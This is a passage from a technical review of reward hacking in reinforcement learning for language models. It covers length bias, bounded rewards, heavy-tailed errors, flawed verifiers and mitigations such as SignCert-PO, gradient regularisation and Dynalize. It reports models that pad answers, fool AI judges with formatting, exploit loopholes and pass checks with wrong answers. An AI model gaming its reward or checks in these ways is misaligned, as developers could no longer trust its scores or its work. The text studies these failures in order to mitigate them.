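Balancing the data overcorrected for length. The resulting policy gave much shorter answers than the starting model and lost to the ordinary policy nearly twice as often as it won. ODIN lost more often than it won on prompts that Bu and colleagues classed as length-sensitive (26–40), but won more often on length-neutral prompts (30–22). ALBM won more often than it lost on both types of prompt.

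AI judges tend to favour longer answers, which complicates the ranking. ODIN's near-tie may be a better result than it looks because its answers were a fifth shorter, and some of ALBM's lead over ODIN may come from its extra 22 tokens. Bu and colleagues also report that length hacking didn't appear with every model and dataset they tried, and they ran their experiments on those where it did.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

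A length penalty would make the overcorrected reward models described earlier worse. Fein and colleagues avoid having to decide which way the bias runs by editing the reward model's internal representation, a method they call *mechanistic reward shaping*. Just before the final score, the network summarises a prompt and response as a vector $h$. They average this vector over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then remove that component from every response's vector:

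$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The reward model scores $h'$ instead of $h$, which removes any length bonus or penalty that depended on this direction.

The correction reduced bias both towards and against long answers. On the broader RewardBench 2 benchmark, the older DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the recent, overcorrected models, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, because the edit restored some reward to long answers. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

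Fein and colleagues also tested their method on choosing among answers to the same prompt, where a pooled correction may fail. With 64 candidates per AlpacaEval prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five reward models, and the method beat Huang and colleagues' calibration on both measures. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

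Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy. They chose among 64 samples, which puts much less optimisation pressure on a reward model than thousands of policy updates would. A trained policy might learn to pad its answers in ways that the removed direction doesn't capture. The direction also depends on the examples used to find it. For the AlpacaEval test, they had to derive a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

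### When explanations disappear

Balanced data led Bu and colleagues' policy to leave out detail that readers wanted. In reasoning tasks, too much pressure for brevity can make a model omit its reasoning, even if the pressure doesn't come from a length penalty.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to reason step by step and then give a verdict on whether content broke a policy. When the reward depended on whether the verdict was correct, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often became an empty phrase before "True" or "False". The reward had no term for brevity, but the model could earn it without explaining anything. A length penalty would have added a direct incentive to drop the explanation.

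The collapse in length also distorted a quality measure. The rate of factual errors fell during training, but a shorter explanation contains fewer statements that can be wrong. An evaluation that counts errors will therefore favour overcorrected models unless it also checks for omissions.

Liu and colleagues responded by rewarding reasoning whose length fell within a target range. On one content-moderation task, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.54 for a Qwen2.5 model and left it at 0.49 for a Qwen3 model. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so even the Qwen2.5 gain is uncertain. Adding a judge that checked the reasoning against a list of criteria raised the scores to 0.60 and 0.61. Unlike the length reward, which a model can earn with filler, the judge rewarded the content that the extra words were supposed to carry.

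Length can also grow without a length reward. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. In their analysis, when $\lambda$, the setting that controls how far PPO's advantages look ahead, is below 1, the average loss per token is roughly proportional to

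$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $T$ is the response's length and $R$ is the final reward minus the critic's last prediction. As with GRPO's length divisor, this favours longer responses when $R$ is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose a second phase of training on problems that the model solves at least sometimes. They report much shorter reasoning with equal or better accuracy and no length penalty. If persistent failure is what makes the answers long, easier problems address the cause, while a penalty charges the policy for a symptom.

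### Telling useful detail from padding

All these corrections must decide how much of the preference for long answers is legitimate, and raw correlations between length and correctness can't settle that. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong ones 10,436. Hard problems produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong, so this gap is weaker evidence for brevity than it looks. The gap was much smaller for another model, Phi-4, on a set of multiple-choice science questions, where correct answers averaged 383 tokens and incorrect ones 406.

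The cleanest approach is to vary length while holding correctness fixed, as Fein and colleagues did with their concise and padded answers. This works for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where extra sentences may improve an answer.

Bu and colleagues tested how much reward models rely on length when judging answers to open-ended questions. They lengthened the preferred answer in each pair and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. They repeated this on forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, and compared the results with the correlation between length and human ratings in each category. The ordinary reward model relied too heavily on length in every category. ODIN relied on it little, even where human ratings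 rose with length, and ALBM followed the human pattern more closely.

Other studies control for length when comparing quality, either by using length-controlled win rates or by matching policies with similar average lengths. These methods can show whether a policy improved in ways other than writing more, but not whether the extra length was worthwhile, because they adjust for useful detail and padding alike.

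Equal accuracy on pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one isn't a neutral standard either, although Zhao and colleagues treat it as a sign of balance. If people prefer the longer of two answers 58% of the time, as in Zhao and colleagues' test set, a reward model that is unsure about the content will predict their choices better by favouring the longer one. Whether it should do so depends on why people chose the longer answer, which a record of their choices doesn't show. The paper leaves open whether the right correlation between preference and length is zero.

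## Why a bounded reward can still be hacked

A length penalty can rank a padded answer below a better one because it uses the answer's length as well as its score. Clipping, normalisation and the sigmoid use only the score, which limits the mistakes they can correct.

### The order of responses stays the same

Let $f$ be any increasing function, applied to the scores of all responses to a prompt. If the padded response D scores higher than B, the reader's favourite, then $f(r_D) \ge f(r_B)$. Subtracting a baseline and dividing by a positive number keep this order, so D's advantage is never below B's. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the policy's odds of D against B are the reference model's odds multiplied by

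$$e^{(f(r_D)-f(r_B))/\beta} \ge 1.$$

Therefore, no choice of $f$ can make D less likely relative to B at that optimum than it was before training. Bounding the reward makes training favour D less strongly, but it does not make training favour B over D.

This argument holds for individual responses but not for averages. Suppose one habit scores 6.0 half the time and −2.0 otherwise, while a plainer habit always scores 1.5. The first habit has the higher average raw reward, 2.0 against 1.5. Under PAR, with a reference score of 1.0, it averages 0.52 and the plainer habit 0.62. Bounding can therefore steer a policy away from a trick that often fails, as long as the policy can't predict when the trick will work. Padding that reliably scores 6.0 would still earn more than the plainer habit.

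*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares reward clipping with a defence that changes how responses are ranked. This defence uses a trained policy's responses to reconstruct the reward it learned to pursue, splits that reward into interpretable features, and subtracts the features that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. In a test with a known true reward, plain PPO reached 3.52, clipping at 4 reached 3.72 and subtracting the suspect features reached 4.38. The comparison covers only one clipping bound, and the feature method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to remove.

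### How far a KL penalty limits a bounded reward

A bound does matter in combination with a KL penalty. If all rewards lie within a fixed range, the optimal policy can raise the odds of one response against another by at most

$$e^{\text{range}/\beta}.$$

The same limit applies to whole classes of responses, such as all those that contain a particular trick. The table shows the limit for rewards between 0 and 1. The last column assumes that the reference model uses the trick once in a million responses.

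| $\beta$ | Largest increase in the odds | Highest share of responses with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | 99.8% |
| 0.005 | $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$ times | Practically 100% |

The last row uses the coefficient from the main PAR experiments. With that coefficient, the bound rules out almost none of the habits the starting model might plausibly have, so PAR's good results must come from what happens before convergence.

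A penalty strong enough for the reward bound to limit hacking also limits improvement. At $\beta = 0.2$, an excellent kind of answer that the reference model writes once in 1,000 attempts can make up at most 13% of the optimal policy's responses.

A policy trained without a KL penalty can hack even a bounded reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Another language model, which could see the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies in these experiments learned to fool the judge with odd formatting. Adding a KL penalty brought accuracy to 55.5%.

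### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) provides the strongest theoretical case for bounding rewards. It models the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is a response's true quality and $X$ is the error in its score. The effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

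Suppose a policy stays close to the reference model but raises the probability of scores above some very high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Its average reward goes up by about $c$ or more, at a KL divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

With $c = 10$, $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and a heavy tail $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$, one response in 100,000 now has a scoring error above $t$. This raises the average reward by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003, and a higher threshold would make it even smaller. With a light tail, $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10.

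When the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL penalty, whatever the value of $\beta$. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality barely changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

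A bounded reward prevents a few enormous errors from greatly raising the average. With rewards between 0 and 1, changing one response in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average. But the bound has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead, as in $\sigma(\mathbb{E}[U])$, doesn't solve the problem. A few enormous errors can still raise the average, and once the sigmoid is nearly flat, the policy does best by reducing its divergence from the reference model.

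Bounding the reward also has a drawback if true quality is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would treat a large loss and a ruinous one alike. The value of a chat answer seldom varies that much, so this drawback matters less for the rewards discussed here.

The remaining failure involves errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no ceiling. One of their examples shows why independence is essential. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and scores are exact except for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, whose errors average zero but have a variance of 4. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting ever higher scores can never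 lift average quality much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but under these assumptions it works out at 1.) Applying a sigmoid to the scores would leave the same middling responses at the top.

Dependence between error and quality also looks like the more common problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They suggest that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues still saw true quality decline.

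They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. Producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.03. With $\beta = 0.005$, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply a response's odds by at most $e^{200}$, far too little to make such gibberish likely. Padding is much easier to reach because it consists of ordinary sentences that the starting model already writes.

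### When the reward is already 0 or 1

Clipping and squashing can only rescale a pass-or-fail reward, so a wrong answer that passes the check still gets the same reward as a right one.

Such answers are common in some training data. The coding model *SWE-agent-LM-32B* learned from recorded attempts to solve software problems. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that in 19.4% of the 873 attempts it covers from the model's training set, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the problem description mentioned.

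*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of how such errors affect reinforcement learning. In one, training is robust to a noisy check and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies even slight tendencies to hack. The kind of error may explain part of the disagreement. Randomly reversed verdicts did little harm in Hou's experiments, but a policy can learn to produce whatever a check consistently misses.

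In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the second account. They gave models puzzles that required inferring a general rule from examples, but the check didn't test whether the answer was general. Models trained on verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes passed without stating a rule. Models without such training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, did not do this.

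In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show how far the amplification can go in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to transform a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the check examined only part of the answer, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed and 40% answers that failed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed the check, but 2.2% were correct.

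The two kinds of passing answer earned the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why one displaced the other. Moya and colleagues explain it through the dynamics of training. In their simplest case, a policy has one adjustable number for each kind of answer. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability of a wrong answer that passes. Under gradient ascent on the reward,

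$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p_G - p_H)(p_H - p_G).$$

Whichever kind of passing answer is more common, correct or wrong, increases its lead because it is sampled and reinforced more often. In a neural network, the two kinds also share weights, so hacking can grow even from a smaller share if the changes that make correct answers more likely than failing ones also favour wrong answers that pass. The shared weights can also favour correct answers. In a simulation where 10% of passing answers were initially wrong, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

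A KL penalty opposes this drift, but it can at most keep the two kinds of passing answer in their original proportions, as with responses tied at a clipping bound.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit by comparing two worlds with the same check and the same responses, but with the correct and incorrect answers among those that pass swapped. The prompts, samples, rewards and gradients are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only this record makes the same updates in both. If it reduces wrong answers in one world, it reduces correct answers in the other. The result covers reward transformations as well as regularisation, because both use only information from the record. No such method can be guaranteed to work on every task, but one can still succeed on a particular task, especially if its designer knows something about what correct answers look like.

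The remedy in the same experiment was to audit some or all of the passing answers to find out whether they were actually correct. A correction to the gradient then lowered the probability of the wrong ones without slowing the growth in passing answers. Auditing every passing answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. These audits were free of mistakes, but human or AI auditors would make some.

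A better check also helps when the reward combines many yes-or-no judgements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical questions, where a language model judged each response against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, performance on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, performance was still improving at the last checkpoint.

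### Discounting advantages with a doubtful sign

Three recent methods keep the original scorer but use information that a transformation of its scores would miss. The first asks how easily a small change to the reward model could turn a positive advantage negative, or the reverse. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it SignCert-PO. Most reward models end by turning an internal vector $h$ into a score with a linear function. The smallest change to that function's weights that can flip the sign of response $j$'s advantage $A_j$ is

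$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. SignCert-PO then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. This moves every advantage towards zero by $\varepsilon$ times the response's distance from the group average, and past zero if the sign was fragile enough.

The next table applies this to the four responses with $\varepsilon = 0.45$ and invented distances.

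| Response | Original advantage | Distance from group average | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reader's rank 2) | −1.0 | 3 | +0.35 |
| B (rank 1) | −0.5 | 3 | +0.85 |
| C (rank 4) | −2.5 | 4 | −0.70 |
| D (rank 3, padded) | +4.0 | 8 | +0.40 |

B now has the largest advantage, which no increasing function of the scores could produce. The change depends on D being unusual for its group. If the policy already pads most of its answers, D will be closer to the average and lose less of its advantage. The method also can't detect a bias that is firmly embedded in the reward model, because small changes to the model's weights won't remove it.

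Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO with a stronger "gold" model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues had done. The table shows each policy's win rate against reference answers.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
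| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO's gains were largest with small reward models and little preference data, and it added almost no computing time. On Pythia 1B, its final true reward was higher than Dr. GRPO's peak, so stopping Dr. GRPO early would not have matched it. However, both methods collapsed when $\beta$ was 0.001, so SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. The experimenters chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

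Bounding the reward could make up for one of SignCert-PO's weaknesses. Ono and colleagues note that a large error on one response shifts the group mean and can flip the signs of the other responses' advantages, as D's score of 6.0 does to A and B. A sigmoid reduces that shift, but the formula for $\Delta_j$ assumes that the reward is linear in $h$, so it would have to include the sigmoid's slope. Ono and colleagues combined SignCert-PO with methods that change the reward model but didn't report a test with bounded rewards.

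### Steering towards flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues instead try to keep the policy where its reward is accurate. Their idea is that a hacked reward often has a sharp peak, where a small change in wording or formatting produces a large change in score. True quality should vary more smoothly between similar responses, so a sharp peak is a sign of error. They look for flatter regions by maximising

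$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularisation. To estimate the extra term's effect, the algorithm moves the weights slightly along the gradient, measures the gradient again and compares the two. In one experiment this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

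The proof linking a flat optimum to a more accurate reward model assumes that responses vary continuously and that similar responses have similar true quality. Text satisfies neither assumption exactly. For example, changing one digit can make a correct answer to a mathematics problem wrong.

The experiments provide better support. The table compares Ackermann and colleagues' method against a KL penalty. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the other figures are accuracies on school mathematics problems.

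| Task and model | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, answer check, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last two rows use the bounded judge score described earlier, so the method can work with a bounded reward. Its gains were largest in those rows and much smaller with the reliable answer check.

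Gradient regularisation did less well in an independent test. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to 0 after two. Gradient regularisation slowed the hacking but did not prevent it, with corresponding figures of 0.509, 0.39 and 0.

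A loophole that works every time may form a broad, flat region of high reward, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such a region. Deng and colleagues had more success with a different constraint. They briefly trained the model on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its weights moved, and confined later updates to those directions. The best version's true reward was still 0.529 after two passes. This method needs clean data as well as the reward, and they tested it on only one model and one loophole.

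The same weakness could cause trouble if developers combine gradient regularisation with a saturating reward. PAR's curve is almost flat at D's score, so a policy that pads every answer may have a small gradient simply because its rewards are close to 1. The regularisation strength $\gamma$ also needs retuning when rewards are rescaled, because dividing rewards by $s$ divides $J$ by $s$ but the squared gradient by $s^2$, which has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\gamma$ by $s$.

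### Writing penalties during training

The third approach looks for new tricks as they spread and subtracts a penalty for each. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced it in October 2026 as Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to a list. A second model then checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

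$$r = r_{\mathrm{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered}).$$

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and creative writing. They measured quality with outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for writing. "Late" means the average over steps 150 to 200.

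| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, late | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising after benchmark scores had begun to fall. Dynalize improved the best checkpoint as well as the late ones, so it would still help a developer who saves the best checkpoint. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint.

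Many of the habits were harmless in a single response and became a fault only when repeated across many responses. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies ended up beginning with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Capping the total reward would not have revealed either habit.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra preference pairs that targeted the counselling habits they had found. Reinforcement learning against the new reward model still raised its scores while MindEval scores fell, and most of the habits that appeared were different from the earlier ones. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the retrained model alone. Dynalize responds with a delay, because a trick must show up in several responses before the first model can describe it, and checking every response takes extra computation.

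Dynalize should work well with bounded rewards, although Baldo and colleagues subtracted their penalties from raw scores. In the four-response example, D leads B by 4.5 points in raw reward, so a penalty of 0.5 for padding would leave D well ahead. Under PAR the lead is only 0.37, and the same penalty would put D below B. This works only if the developer subtracts the penalty after applying the sigmoid. Subtracting it from the raw score first would lower D's reward only from 0.993 to 0.989, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at that score.
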